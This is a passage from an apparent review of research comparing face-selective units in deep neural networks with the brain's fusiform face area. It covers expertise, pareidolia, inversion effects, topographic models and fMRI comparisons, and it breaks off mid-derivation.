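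Another objection is that expertise changes much more of the brain than the FFA. Harel and colleagues (2013), in *Beyond perceptual expertise*, list expertise effects in other face-selective areas, in regions for objects and scenes, and outside the visual cortex. Gauthier's own early studies found some of these effects. Experts may simply pay more attention to what they are experts in, which would raise activity in many areas.

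Gauthier replies that real expertise should affect many visual processes, only some of which involve the FFA. In two studies by Gauthier and co-workers, making cars irrelevant to the task, or otherwise increasing demands on attention, reduced expertise effects in most areas but not in the middle part of the FFA. This is evidence against attention alone explaining the effect there.

### A network that learns faces and then Greebles

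In *Why is the Fusiform Face Area Recruited for Other Domains of Expertise?*, Cottrell (2018) summarises a decade of simulations that address why a face region would be useful for other things. The basic experiment compares how quickly two small networks learn to distinguish Greebles, computer-generated figures that share a few parts in a common arrangement. One network first learns to sort pictures into broad categories, such as cups, cans and books. The other first learns to tell individuals apart within a category, such as one person's face from another's.

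The network trained on individual faces always learned the Greebles faster. Networks first trained to tell apart individual cups, cans or books also learned them faster, so faces were not essential. By Cottrell's reasoning, a brain area that specialized in telling cans apart would also take on the Greebles.

Cottrell's explanation is a "spreading transform". A network that has to call many different books by the same name learns to give them similar codes, while one that has to tell the books apart learns to exaggerate their differences. This exaggeration carries over to new things, so the Greebles are well separated before the network has learned anything about them. The exaggeration also keeps growing after the network has mastered its first task. The expert networks learned their first task in fewer than 100 passes through the training pictures, but the more they practiced it after that,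 the faster they learned Greebles.

In *Are Face and Object Recognition Independent?*, Wang, Gauthier and Cottrell (2016) used the same kind of model to study differences between people. In their simulations, accuracy with faces and accuracy with other objects became more closely related as the model gained experience with the objects, as Gauthier's group had reported in people. This happened when the model learned fine distinctions, such as those between white, brown and portobello mushrooms, but not when it learned only broad categories. If the same resources serve both tasks, a model with good resources will do well at both.

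Cottrell found that face training prepares a network for fine distinctions better than object training does, whereas Kanwisher, Gupta and Dobs found the reverse. These results need not conflict, because the object networks were different. Cottrell's learned only a few broad categories, so it did not need to distinguish between members of the same category. A modern object network has to separate hundreds of categories, many of them similar, in widely varying photographs. It probably has to exaggerate small differences too, and it learns about a much wider range of shapes and textures than a face network does.

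Cottrell mentions a version of the race that addresses part of this concern. The two networks received the same pictures of letters and had the same number of possible answers, but one had to name the letter and the other the font. The font network, which still counted as the expert, had the advantage, so task difficulty isn't what matters most in these models. This version did not test the rest of the concern, which is the variety of the training pictures.

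Both findings can be true, because learning faces prepares a network for fine distinctions better than learning a few broad categories does, but less well than learning a wide variety of objects. The implication for the brain depends on which of the two object networks is more like the object areas around the FFA. People learn thousands of kinds of object, so the network trained on the wider variety seems the closer match, which favours Kanwisher's side. But this argument is about which arrangement would be efficient, so it would not refute any scans showing that the FFA of car experts responds more to cars.

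### Similar effects from separate systems

Both sides have often used a behavioural test that measures how much harder things are to recognise upside down. Inversion impairs face recognition more than recognition of most objects, but some studies have found an equally large effect when dog experts recognise dogs and when bird experts recognise individual birds. Researchers took this as a sign that recognising faces and recognising dogs involve a shared mechanism.

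Yovel, Grosbard and Abudraham (2024), in *Deep learning models challenge the prevailing assumption that face-like effects for objects*, question that inference. They made four copies of a VGG16 trained on 500 classes of inanimate objects, then trained each copy on 30 classes of a different kind (objects, bird species, individual people or individual birds), with 100 pictures per class. They tested whether each copy could tell if two new pictures belonged to the same class, first with the pictures upright and then upside down.

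The inversion effects for faces and for individual birds did not differ significantly, and both were much larger than the effects for objects and bird species. But the large effect for faces appeared only in the network trained on faces, and the large effect for birds appeared only in the network trained on individual birds, so similarly large effects can come from networks with no expertise in common.

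This is a good argument against inferring a shared mechanism from a shared effect. It is weaker evidence for separate systems in the brain, because the researchers created the separation by training a separate copy of the network on each kind of picture. A person who is an expert in both faces and birds has learned both with one brain. The combined network of Dobs and colleagues is closer to that case, and it did divide its filters between its two tasks, although the second task was recognizing ordinary objects instead of individual birds.

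Expertise in these networks can be narrow even within faces. In *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026) trained 1,224 copies of VGG16 on pictures of White adults, using between 2 and 1,000 people and up to 300 pictures of each. As the number of training pictures increased, the networks became much better at matching new pictures of White adults, but improved less with Asian faces and with infants. On a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect matching), the networks' advantage for White over Asian faces grew from 0.016 with the fewest training pictures to 0.175 with around 10,000 or more.

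A good part of the gain from learning to tell White faces apart did not carry over to Asian faces, which have the same parts in the same arrangement. If the training had produced a general skill at telling individuals apart, most of the gain should have carried over. Performance with Asian faces did improve, so the result doesn't refute the spreading transform, but it suggests that the transform works best on whatever varies among the training pictures.

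### Division in space

The face filters in the network of Dobs and colleagues have no location relative to one another. A layer's filters form a list, and reordering them along with their connections would not change what the network computes. In the brain, face cells cluster in patches. To explain the patches, researchers have to give the units positions and make those positions affect what the units learn.

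Several groups have done this by placing the units on a flat sheet and adding a second term to the training error:

$$\text{total error} = \text{task error} + \alpha \times \text{spatial cost}$$

The constant α sets how much the layout matters. A simple version of the spatial cost is

$$\text{spatial cost} = 1 - \operatorname{corr}\!\left(r_{ij},\; \frac{1}{d_{ij}}\right)$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between the responses of units $i$ and $j$ across a batch of pictures, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them on the sheet. The outer correlation runs over all pairs in a neighbourhood. The cost is low when close pairs respond alike and distant pairs respond differently.

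Suppose three units, A, B and C, sit in a row, with B one step from A and C two steps beyond B. Two of them respond to faces and have a correlation of 0.9, while the third responds to chairs and has a correlation of 0.1 with each of the others. The loss is about 0.03 if the face units are A and B, the closest pair, and about 1.69 if they are A and C, at opposite ends.

The units' positions are fixed, so training lowers the spatial loss by changing what they respond to. If a unit happens to respond slightly more to faces, its neighbours start to do the same, because responding to the same pictures lowers the loss. The cluster stops growing when the task requires the neighbouring units to do something else. The loss groups any units whose responses rise and fall together, without reference to faces. Units that prefer faces are grouped because the same pictures excite them all.

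Lee and colleagues (2020) and Margalit and colleagues (2024) used penalties of this kind in vision networks, with a separate sheet for each layer, and obtained patches for faces and other categories. Margalit and colleagues' main network learned from ImageNet without labels, so the patches did not require training on a face task. Rewarding neighbouring units for similar responses is a convenient substitute for what probably matters in a brain, which is keeping connections short to save space and energy. Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut (2022) penalized long connections directly in *A connectivity-constrained computational account of topographic organization in primate high-level visual cortex*. Their network, trained on faces, objects and scenes, also formed clusters for each.

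### A face cluster in a much larger model

In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to a far more capable network that processes video, sound and text. To make their model, Topo-Omni, they placed all the network's layers on one continuous sheet and continued its training on about 4,500 videos. The task loss kept its answers close to those of the original network while the spatial loss rearranged its responses across the sheet.

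A localizer comparing faces with objects picked out a compact group of 339 units in the part of the sheet that handles vision. On separate localizer runs, the group responded more to faces than to any other category, but the preference was mild, at 0.36 standard deviations. If the responses follow bell curves, a random face would draw a stronger response than a random picture of something else about 60% of the time.

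The units nevertheless strongly influenced what the model reported. When AlKhamissi and colleagues suppressed the most face-selective 10% of units in the vision part, accuracy on faces fell almost to zero, while the model kept most of its accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing the units for those other categories barely reduced face accuracy. When the researchers instead pushed 15% of the face-selective units towards their "face" response, the model reported a face for nearly every picture, whatever it showed.

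Topo-Omni is poor evidence about where face selectivity comes from, because the original model had already learned from pictures paired with text that can mention faces. It is more useful for showing what the spatial loss adds. AlKhamissi and colleagues also trained a version without that loss, and its selected units matched the response profiles of human brain regions about as well. They add that researchers can do the same kind of lesion in a network without a sheet. The spatial loss therefore seems to affect where the face-selective units are much more than whether there are any.

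The spatial penalty also did little harm to Topo-Omni's performance. The model scored 43.8% on a test that combines pictures, sound and text, against 43.7% for the version without the penalty. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that in earlier models, the layout worsened either task performance or the match to the brain. A large network may thus be able to cluster its units with almost no loss of performance, which would help explain why a brain that has to limit its wiring would do so. They caution that gradients present during development, inborn connections and the statistics of visual input probably also shape the cortex, and that their model can't separate these influences.

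### Networks with ready-made compartments

Building a network from separate modules does not guarantee that training will give them different functions. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found that the modules in small networks often failed to specialise. Specialisation arose only when the features of the environment were clearly separable, and mostly when the network had limited resources.

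The combined network of Dobs and colleagues seems to meet the first condition, because face features work poorly for recognizing objects and object features work poorly for recognizing faces. It is less clear that the network meets the second, because VGG16 is large. If Béna and Goodman's result extends to such networks, smaller versions should separate face and object processing more sharply.

A mixture-of-experts network is divided by design into several subnetworks, called experts, and a small gating network sends each input to a few of them. Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026), in *Beyond Routing*, built such networks for vision with 4, 8 or 16 experts, two of which processed each picture. They trained the networks without labels on 100,000 photographs, by having them match altered copies of the same photograph, and repeated the training from ten random starting points for each size.

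The main division, which recurred across networks, was between living and non-living things. Faces did not stand out in the same way. In the four-expert network, the gating network sent animals and body parts to one expert, animals and earthy or powdery things to another, and furnishings, technology and vehicles to the remaining two.

Tangtartharakul and Storrs also found that the pictures an expert receives are a poor guide to what it responds to. One expert seemed to prefer deer. When they tested it on a much more varied collection of 1,854 kinds of object, it preferred grainy textures, which the deer photographs shared. As with the candidate units in untrained networks, an apparent preference for a category on one set of pictures turned out to be a preference for something simpler when tested on another.

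The lack of an obvious face expert is only weak evidence that general learners don't set faces apart. Each expert had to handle a sizeable share of the pictures, because the training penalised networks that used some experts much more than others. With 16 experts and two per picture, an evenly used expert handles one picture in eight, so an expert could handle faces alone only if about one picture in eight showed a face. The labelled part of the collection consists of animals and vehicles, with no category for people. These networks also never had to tell one person from another, unlike the combined network of Dobs and colleagues. A few units within an expert could still be face-selective, as in an ordinary network, without the whole expert preferring faces.

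## Tests with illusory and inverted faces

A unit that prefers photographs of faces might only be detecting skin colour, hair or a round outline. Testing it on more photographs of faces can't rule this out, because most of them share these properties. Researchers therefore use pictures that separate what a face is made of from how its parts are arranged.

Seeing a face in an object, such as an electrical socket that looks like a surprised face, is called pareidolia. These illusory faces have "eyes" and a "mouth" in roughly the right places but no skin or hair. Turning a photograph of a real face upside down, by contrast, keeps every pixel, and therefore the colours, contrast and balance of fine and coarse detail, but puts the mouth above the eyes.

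A unit could pass either test by responding to a feature simpler than a face. Many illusory faces contain dark round spots, and a unit could respond to those spots wherever they appeared. Turning a face upside down moves the hair to the bottom, so a unit that responds to a dark band along the top would respond less. Even the candidate units that Baek and colleagues found in untrained networks responded less to upside-down faces.

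### Five kinds of training

In *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, Gupta and Dobs (2025) asked what a network must learn to represent illusory faces as the human brain does. They compared five VGG16 networks. One was the network from the earlier lesion experiments, which was trained on both people and objects. The other four were trained on different tasks, using all of that network's training pictures, only the faces, or only the objects. One of these four, for example, had to name the objects but could put all the faces into a single "face" category.

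The test set had 32 illusory faces, 32 real faces and 32 ordinary objects of the same kinds as the illusory faces, such as bell peppers and coffee cups. Wardle and co-workers had already shown these pictures to 22 people while recording their brain activity with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head and can follow changes within milliseconds. Gupta and Dobs compared the networks with these recordings and collected no new judgements from people.

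A brain recording and a network layer have no units in common, so the comparison used the relations between pictures. For each pair of pictures $i$ and $j$, the dissimilarity is

$$d_{ij} = 1 - \operatorname{corr}(a_i, a_j)$$

where $a_i$ is the pattern of responses to picture $i$. With 96 pictures there are 4,560 pairs, and the brain and the network each produce one such list of dissimilarities. If the two lists correlate, the pictures that look alike to the network also produce similar activity in the brain.

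Gupta and Dobs also made two idealised lists, one in which illusory faces were the same as real faces and different from objects, and one in which they were the same as objects and different from real faces. The brain's correlation with the first list peaked at 0.08, 165 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and its correlation with the second peaked at 0.20, at 255 milliseconds. The brain thus seems to register some likeness to a face early on, but the likeness to ordinary objects was stronger almost throughout.

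The table shows how well each network's penultimate layer matched the brain and the results of a test of which parts of the illusory faces mattered. For that test, Gupta and Dobs retrained the last layers of each network to sort pictures into faces and objects. They then covered one part of each illusory face at a time and noted whether this weakened the evidence for "face". The last two columns give the share of the eye and mouth areas where covering the image weakened that evidence.

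| Training | Peak correlation with the brain | Eyes | Mouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify people, name objects | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Name objects | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Name objects, detect faces | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Identify people | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Identify people, detect objects | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

Training on objects mattered most for the match with the brain. Adding face identification didn't improve it, contrary to what Gupta and Dobs had expected. The network trained only to identify people separated real faces sharply from everything else and grouped illusory faces with objects. Learning to name objects seems to encourage features general enough to respond to a face-like pepper, and training only on faces doesn't require such features.

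Four of the five networks relied on the mouth to a similar extent, but only the one trained both to identify people and to name objects clearly relied on the eyes. Earlier work had found that the eyes are the most important feature for people who see illusory faces. Gupta and Dobs conclude that human-like pareidolia may come from learning both tasks.

That conclusion depends on 32 pictures and apparently one network for each kind of training, so chance differences between networks could account for some of it. The eye and mouth figures measure how much of an area mattered, not how strongly it mattered. When Gupta and Dobs matched the pictures for simple properties such as brightness, illusory faces became less similar to real ones in the networks, so some of the original similarity did not come from the arrangement of eyes and mouth.

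The object-trained network had also seen faces during training, since many ImageNet photographs of objects include people. Zhao and colleagues provide a partial check. They showed 300 illusory faces to their five object-trained networks with retrained last layers. The networks classified 13–20% of the illusory faces as faces, compared with 5–7% of ordinary pictures.

In their second experiment, they removed people from the original training pictures, and the difference was 6–13 percentage points. When they also removed animals, it was 2–11 points and no longer significant in two of the five networks. So some sensitivity to face-like arrangements can develop with few or no faces in the original training, although the last layer was still trained on labelled faces. These networks also misclassified 11–41% of the ordinary pictures as faces. Those pictures came from STL-10, which contains animals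 and vehicles, so animals' faces may explain some of the errors.

### When a model answers "human"

Researchers can directly ask models that combine vision and language what kind of face they detect. In *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026) tested whether the answer "human" depends on a face-like arrangement. They used FacesInThings, a collection of photographs in which people marked illusory faces and described how each one looked. Of the 4,522 labelled faces, people saw 1,114 as human-like and the other 3,408 as animals, cartoon characters, aliens or something else.

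Each model had to choose between "human", "animal", "cartoon", "alien" and "other". For 400 of the faces that people had not read as human, Chen and colleagues also made three control pictures. One was a piece of background from the same photograph, another was the face cut into an 8-by-8 grid and shuffled, and the last was a plain patch of the face's average colour. Their measure of selectivity is a simple difference:

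$$\Delta = p_{\text{face-like region}} - p_{\text{control}}$$

where each $p$ is the share of pictures that the model labelled "human". If the answer depends on the arrangement, the difference should be positive for every control. The table gives the percentages when the instructions defined "human" as "a human face".

| Model | Illusory face | Background | Shuffled face | Plain colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
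| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0 | 12.2 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2 | 51.5 | 59.0 | 100 |
| SmolVLM | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 18.8 | 28.2 | 86.0 | 31.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 43.8 | 50.5 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 0.5 |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, which both generate text, look similar in the first column, but only LLaVA-1.5 answered "human" mainly when the face-like arrangement was present. Qwen2-VL labelled every plain patch "human". When Chen and colleagues asked it to describe 20 such patches, it described a person each time, and it gave the same description when given no picture. SmolVLM rarely answered "human" for illusory faces, but it almost never did so for the controls, and it recognised nearly all real faces.

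The two CLIP models label a picture with whichever written description matches it best. They labelled shuffled faces "human" far more often than intact ones, probably because none of the alternatives fitted a shuffled picture well. When Chen and colleagues used four descriptions for each category, including concrete ones such as a texture that is not a face, the pattern reversed. The larger model then labelled 35.5% of illusory faces "human", compared with 19.8% of shuffled ones and none of the plain patches.

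LLaVA-1.5's answers also depended on the wording of the prompt. When the prompt gave only the category names, the model showed no consistent preference for illusory faces. When the prompt mentioned that the picture might contain a face-like pattern, the model answered "human" for 96.2% of illusory faces and for every plain patch. The wording of a question can therefore change whether a model's answers appear face-selective, even though its visual units stay the same.

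Chen and colleagues suggest that models learn the word "face" from captions in which it usually refers to a person's face, so they treat any face as human. They point out that ViT-B/16, which uses no text, rarely chose "human". But that comparison is uneven, because ViT-B/16 classified each picture by its similarity to illusory faces that people had already labelled. All six models are small by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages may not apply to the strongest models.

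*Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (Lin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses "pareidolia" differently, to mean that a model adds a pattern that is not in its input. Lin and colleagues gave white noise, in which every pixel is random, to DINO, DINOv2 and DINOv3, three families of self-supervised vision transformers. The responses still formed smooth patterns across the picture, faintly in DINO and strongly in the two later families. These patterns were waves and gradients, not faces.

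They trace the effect to training models to predict the content of hidden patches. Their finding matters for anyone recording from these models, though it does not concern illusory faces. In the middle-sized DINOv3 model, 2% of the directions in which responses can vary accounted for 65% of the variation on natural pictures, and those directions also formed patterns on noise. A unit's response may therefore partly reflect a patch's position, which is a reason to include noise or blank pictures among the controls.

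### Upside-down faces

Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks*, found a human-like inversion effect in networks trained to recognise people, but not in networks trained to recognise objects. A network trained to detect faces as well as name objects did not show the effect, even when its training included as much face data as that of the network trained to recognise people.

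A network trained to tell cars apart did worse with upside-down cars, so the inversion effect isn't unique to faces. Networks trained on upside-down faces did better with those than with upright ones. The effect seems to depend on learning fine distinctions among things that nearly always appear the same way up.

Guy and colleagues found that the effect grows with training. They tested their networks on 3,506 pairs of photographs, upright and upside down. On the same 0.5-to-1 scale as before, the advantage for upright faces was 0.001 in networks trained on fewer than ten pictures, 0.018 with hundreds, 0.089 with thousands and 0.18 with tens of thousands. Performance improved steeply for upright faces but plateaued at a low level for inverted ones. The networks had trained only on White faces, yet those trained on the most pictures also had an advantage of 0.151 for upright Asian faces. Much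 of what they had learned about orientation therefore carried over.

Zhao and colleagues appear to contradict the 2023 result. In their networks trained on objects, turning new faces upside down reduced accuracy by 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points, while accuracy on upside-down objects stayed the same or rose slightly. Four of the five networks still showed the effect for faces after training on pictures without people or animals. Including animals in the training pictures increased the effect by only 1.5 points on average.

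However, the two studies tested different abilities. Zhao and colleagues measured how often a network classified a picture as a face or an object, whereas the human effect concerns recognising who someone is. They also trained the last layer to identify 1,000 people, and the networks first trained on ImageNet had an average accuracy of 34%. The researchers do not report testing identification with upside-down faces.

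The task of sorting faces from objects also makes it likely that inversion will affect the two differently. The last layer learned what upright faces look like, so an upside-down face provides weaker evidence for "face", and the network classifies some of these faces as objects. There is no particular reason why turning a car upside down would make it look more like a face, so the network still classifies it correctly. The same asymmetry would arise with any category that the last layer had to separate from everything else, if pictures of that category were usually the same way up.

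Another explanation, from Zhao and colleagues, is that earlier researchers recorded responses to faces from object-trained networks without first giving those networks a way to process faces. But the 2023 study included a network trained to detect faces, which still lacked the human-like effect. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what counts as an inversion effect. Object training can provide features that depend on a face's orientation, but a human-like drop in recognising people when their faces are inverted seems to require practice in telling people apart.

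Caution is also needed because a network that recognises upright faces poorly has little accuracy to lose when they are inverted, so it may show no inversion effect even if its features depend on orientation. The weakly selective filters in the face-deprived network, which showed no inversion effect, likewise had little selectivity to lose. Testing the 1,000-person networks with upside-down faces, and comparing them with face-trained networks of similar upright accuracy, would address both problems.

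### An arrangement, not yet a person

Studies of networks trained to identify people suggest what that training adds. Strehle, Bendiksen and O’Toole (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, altered photographs either by changing the distances between features or by replacing the eyes or mouth with someone else's. Changing the distances affected the networks' responses more. Tian, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *The Face Inversion Effect in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, examined VGG-Face, also trained to identify people, and concluded that it represents upside-down faces much as it represents objects. These networks depend heavily on the exact layout of an upright face, which would explain why inverting the face impairs their performance so much.

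A network trained on objects can still predict much of how people judge facial similarity. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, asked 864 people to rank pairs of faces by similarity and compared the rankings with six VGG16 networks. Across all the tests, a network trained to name objects predicted the rankings about as well as one trained to identify people, though the identity-trained network did better on randomly chosen realistic faces. Identity training is therefore needed for the inversion effect, but not for every human-like aspect of face perception.

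There is less evidence about face-selective units themselves. Gupta and Dobs compared whole layers, and Chen and colleagues compared answers. Zhao and colleagues came closest to testing such units, by looking at units whose responses tracked correct answers about faces. In all five of their ImageNet-trained networks, these units' average response to illusory faces was closer to their response to objects than to their response to real faces, by a factor of more than two. Some of the published distances fall outside their own confidence intervals, so the exact values are doubtful, but the intervals also place the response to illusory faces closer to the response to objects.

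A face-like arrangement alone therefore produces only part of the response that a real face does, and skin, hair and outline probably account for much of the rest. The FFA also responds to illusory faces, but nobody has yet used a standard localizer to pick face-selective units in a network and then shown those units illusory faces alongside shuffled versions of the same pictures. Until someone does, these tests support at most the claim that general visual learning can produce sensitivity to a rough, upright, face-like layout. Recognizing individual faces with the same pattern of errors as humans takes further training.

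## Comparisons with face regions in the human brain

A network unit and the FFA can both count as face-selective yet respond quite differently to pictures of animal faces, drawn faces or no face at all. In 2026, two groups compared them in detail and published opposite conclusions within three months of each other. Both were following up an earlier, more favourable result.

### Predicting the FFA from face-selective units

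Prince and colleagues tried to predict the FFA's response to a photograph from the face-selective units in their self-supervised AlexNet. They used the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public collection of fMRI scans from eight people who each looked at thousands of everyday photographs. For each voxel they fitted a weighted sum, which in simplified form is

$$\hat v(x) = b + \sum_i w_i\,u_i(x), \qquad w_i \ge 0$$

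where $u_i(x)$ is the response of face-selective unit $i$ to picture $x$, $w_i$ is its weight and $b$ is a constant. A penalty on the size of the weights pushed most of them to zero, so each voxel's prediction relied on relatively few units. The group fitted the weights on 1,000 photographs, chose the best layer with another 1,000, and tested the predictions on 515 photographs that all eight people had seen.

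Excluding negative weights matters because face regions and scene regions often respond in opposite ways. Suppose a scene-selective unit responds with 9 to a landscape and 1 to a portrait, while a voxel in the FFA responds with 0 to the landscape and 8 to the portrait. With a weight of −1 and a constant of 9, the scene unit predicts the voxel's responses perfectly. When Prince and colleagues allowed negative weights, units selective for any of their four categories predicted the brain regions reasonably well. With only positive weights, the best predictors of a region were nearly always the units selective for the same category.

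Under this rule, the predicted and measured responses of FFA-1, one of the dataset's two subdivisions of the FFA, had an average correlation of 0.58. The group also compared how much the responses to each pair of pictures differed, as Gupta and Dobs did when comparing networks with MEG recordings. Across the 132,355 pairs formed from 515 pictures, the predicted and measured differences had a correlation of 0.47. Units from an untrained network did much worse and captured almost none of the similarities.

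An AlexNet trained only to identify people also did worse, with correlations of 0.32 for the responses and 0.16 for the similarities. It was good at identifying people, since a classifier trained on its responses identified about 84% of pictures of people who were not in its training set. Prince and colleagues also gave it an advantage in the fitting by letting it use every unit in a layer. This poorer result agrees with the MEG comparison, in which training on objects mattered most for the match with the brain.

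The test photographs show everyday scenes, many of them without a clear face, so a good score depends largely on predicting how the FFA responds to things like food, animals and furniture. A network trained only to tell faces apart has not been trained to represent those well, so its score does not show that the FFA has little to do with identifying people. The network might do comparatively better on a test with hundreds of close-up portraits.

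Because the weights are fitted, the prediction can also leave out face-selective units that respond unlike the FFA and use only the rest. A correlation of 0.58 therefore shows that some of the face-selective units are useful for predicting the FFA's responses, not that the whole group responds as the FFA does.

### Forty kinds of picture

Janini and Cichy did not fit any weights. For each of their eight self-supervised ResNet-50s, they averaged the responses of all the face-selective units in the final stage and compared this average directly with the average response of the FFA's voxels. They used the same pictures and the same comparisons to pick the units in the networks and to locate the FFA in their participants.

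Their test collection had 5,152 pictures in 40 conditions, most of them modelled on well-known experiments. Some conditions contrasted round and angular objects, for example, while others showed animals, cartoon faces or empty rooms. The group scanned 32 people, who saw each condition in blocks of 20 pictures. The resulting profile of the FFA's average response to the 40 conditions had an estimated reliability of 0.985, where 1 is perfect.

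The correlation between this profile and the networks' profiles averaged 0.73. It was still 0.59 when Janini and Cichy left the faces out, so the order of the units' responses to other things, from strongest to weakest, was also similar to the FFA's. Scene-selective units matched the brain's main scene region more closely, with a correlation of 0.93 when scenes were included and 0.83 when they were not.

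Janini and Cichy (2025) reported an earlier version of the experiment in *Brain-Aligned Category-Selective Features from Contrastive Learning*. It had 16 participants and a single network, and gave a correlation of 0.75 for the FFA. The overall match held up in the later version, which had twice as many participants and seven more networks.

The group then checked individual effects that earlier studies had found in the FFA. They tested the networks only for effects that also appeared in their own scans.

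| Effect in the FFA | Face-selective units in the eight networks |
|---|---|
| Prefers round textures and objects to angular ones | same preference in all eight |
| Prefers animals to objects | same preference |
| Prefers animal faces to objects | same preference |
| Prefers illusory faces to matching objects without a "face" | same preference |
| Prefers faces to objects at full size and at a third of the width | same preference |
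| Depends more on what a picture shows than on its size | in four networks; one showed the reverse |
| Prefers a pair of eyes alone to objects | in four networks; three showed the reverse |
| Prefers cartoon faces to objects | in one network; four showed the reverse |

The result for illusory faces is the most direct evidence so far that units selected with a localizer respond to a face-like arrangement. A preference for certain kinds of object can't explain it, because the comparison objects were of the same kinds. But the units could still be responding to the parts rather than their arrangement, since there were no shuffled versions of the pictures to test this.

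The failures with cartoons and eyes also suggest that the units are not as fully tuned to face shape as the FFA is. The cartoons were black line drawings on grey, with the right arrangement but no skin, shading or hair. People see faces in such drawings immediately. Janini and Cichy take the responses to animal and illusory faces as evidence that the units can tolerate some change of texture, but conclude that the units' tuning to face shape is incomplete.

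The result for size may have a different cause. The small pictures had a wide grey border, and the group suggests that the networks lack a human-like way of separating an object from its background. Training had varied size widely, with crops covering 8% to 100% of a photograph.

Janini and Cichy's standard for a shared effect was fairly lenient. They counted how many networks showed a significant effect and asked whether that number was higher than a 5% rate of false positives would produce. With eight networks, the probability of four or more false positives is

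$$\sum_{k=4}^{8}\binom{8}{k}\,0.05^{k}\,0.95^{8-k} \approx 0.0004$$

Four networks are therefore enough to pass easily. The units' preference for texforms of animals over texforms of small objects has exactly this P value, so it probably comes from no more than half of the networks.

### 515 single photographs

Dipani and Ratan Murty used the same eight people and 515 photographs as Prince and colleagues. Like Janini and Cichy, they averaged over voxels and over units without fitting weights, but they kept the response to each photograph separate. They also applied a stricter standard, asking whether a network's units resemble one person's FFA as closely as another person's FFA does.

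Noise in the scans lowers any correlation, so they corrected for it:

$$\tilde r = \frac{r_{12}}{\sqrt{r_{11}\,r_{22}}}$$

Here $r_{12}$ is the measured correlation between two systems, and $r_{11}$ and $r_{22}$ are their reliabilities, estimated from repeated showings of the same photographs. If two people's responses correlate at 0.68 and each person's data have a reliability of 0.70, the corrected value is 0.68 / 0.70, or about 0.97. A network gives the same response every time, so its reliability is 1. Corrected values can come out slightly above 1 because the estimates are uncertain.

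The typical corrected correlation between one person's FFA and another's was 0.98, and 0.99 for the pattern of similarities between pictures. The FFA therefore seems to respond to everyday photographs in nearly the same way in everyone tested, though all eight were volunteers in one study. This is striking because a localizer could pick out a rather different mixture of cells in each brain.

None of the networks came close to the level of agreement between people. The network that matched the brain best overall, a vision transformer trained to match pictures with text, fell short of that level by 0.32 for the average response and by 0.43 for the similarities. Dipani and Ratan Murty had chosen each network's best-matching layer with a separate set of 485 photographs, which should have improved its match.

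They add that the extrastriate body area, a region that responds most strongly to bodies, resembled the FFA more than the face-selective units in many networks did. This is less damning than it sounds, because photographs with a visible face usually show a body as well, so the two regions should often respond strongly to the same ones.

The shortfall in similarities is harder to dismiss, because a network could match the FFA's similarities even if its units had quite different preferences from the brain's cells. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) discusses how standard comparisons can overlook such differences. Suppose two units respond to a face with 1 and 0, and to a house with 0 and 1. The distance between the two response patterns is about 1.41. Rotating the patterns by 45 degrees gives 0.71 and 0.71 for the face and −0.71 and 0.71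 for the house. The distance is still 1.41, but the second unit now responds equally to the face and the house.

Dipani and Ratan Murty also varied the choices that might have caused the mismatch. They tried 25 combinations of thresholds for voxels and units, ranging from t > 3 to t > 11. The smallest typical shortfall in similarities for faces was 0.41. Using a second localizer did not eliminate the shortfall, nor did comparing the units with other category-selective regions.

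In a further check, they dropped the localizer and used the 485 separate photographs to find the single unit in each network's layer that best matched each FFA voxel. The typical shortfall across networks was 0.22 for the average response and 0.50 for the similarities. The 0.22 is better than the 0.32 that the best network achieved with localizer-picked units, so a network's most FFA-like units are not simply its face-selective ones.

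### Removing the face-selective units

Dipani and Ratan Murty then tested whether face-selective units are important for predicting the FFA. They fitted weighted sums of all the units in a layer, of all except the face-selective units, and of the face-selective units alone. Removing the face-selective units hardly affected the predictions, but using only the face-selective units made the predictions substantially worse. The same held when they allowed only sparse, positive weights.

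Prince and colleagues predicted the FFA quite well from face-selective units alone and found them better than units with other preferences. This seems to contradict Dipani and Ratan Murty's result, but Prince and colleagues compared face-selective units with units selective for scenes, bodies or words, whereas Dipani and Ratan Murty compared them with everything else in the layer. That includes units that narrowly missed the threshold and units that respond equally to faces and bodies, like the mixed-selective ones that van Dyck and Dobs described. A fitting procedure can easily combine such units into a substitute for the face-selective ones.

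The removal test therefore shows that information useful for predicting the FFA is spread widely through a layer. The direct comparison without fitted weights is stronger evidence of whether the face-selective units themselves resemble the FFA, because in the removal test other units can make up for the loss of units that match it well.

### How both studies of 2026 can be right

Janini and Cichy conclude that general visual learning is enough to produce human-like selectivity, whereas Dipani and Ratan Murty conclude that the selectivity in networks is distinct from the brain's. Their measurements conflict much less than their conclusions.

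Averaging over a whole condition removes differences between individual pictures. Let $s$ be the share of the variation in responses that lies between conditions, and assume it is the same for brain and network. Let $\rho_c$ be the correlation between their condition averages, and $\rho_e$ the correlation between the picture-to-picture differences that remain within conditions. Then the correlation over single pictures is

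$$r_{\text{single}} = s\rho_c + (1-s)\rho_e$$

and with $m$ pictures averaged in each condition it becomes

$$r_{\text{averaged}} = \frac{s\rho_c + (1-s)\rho_e/m}{s + (1-s)/m}$$

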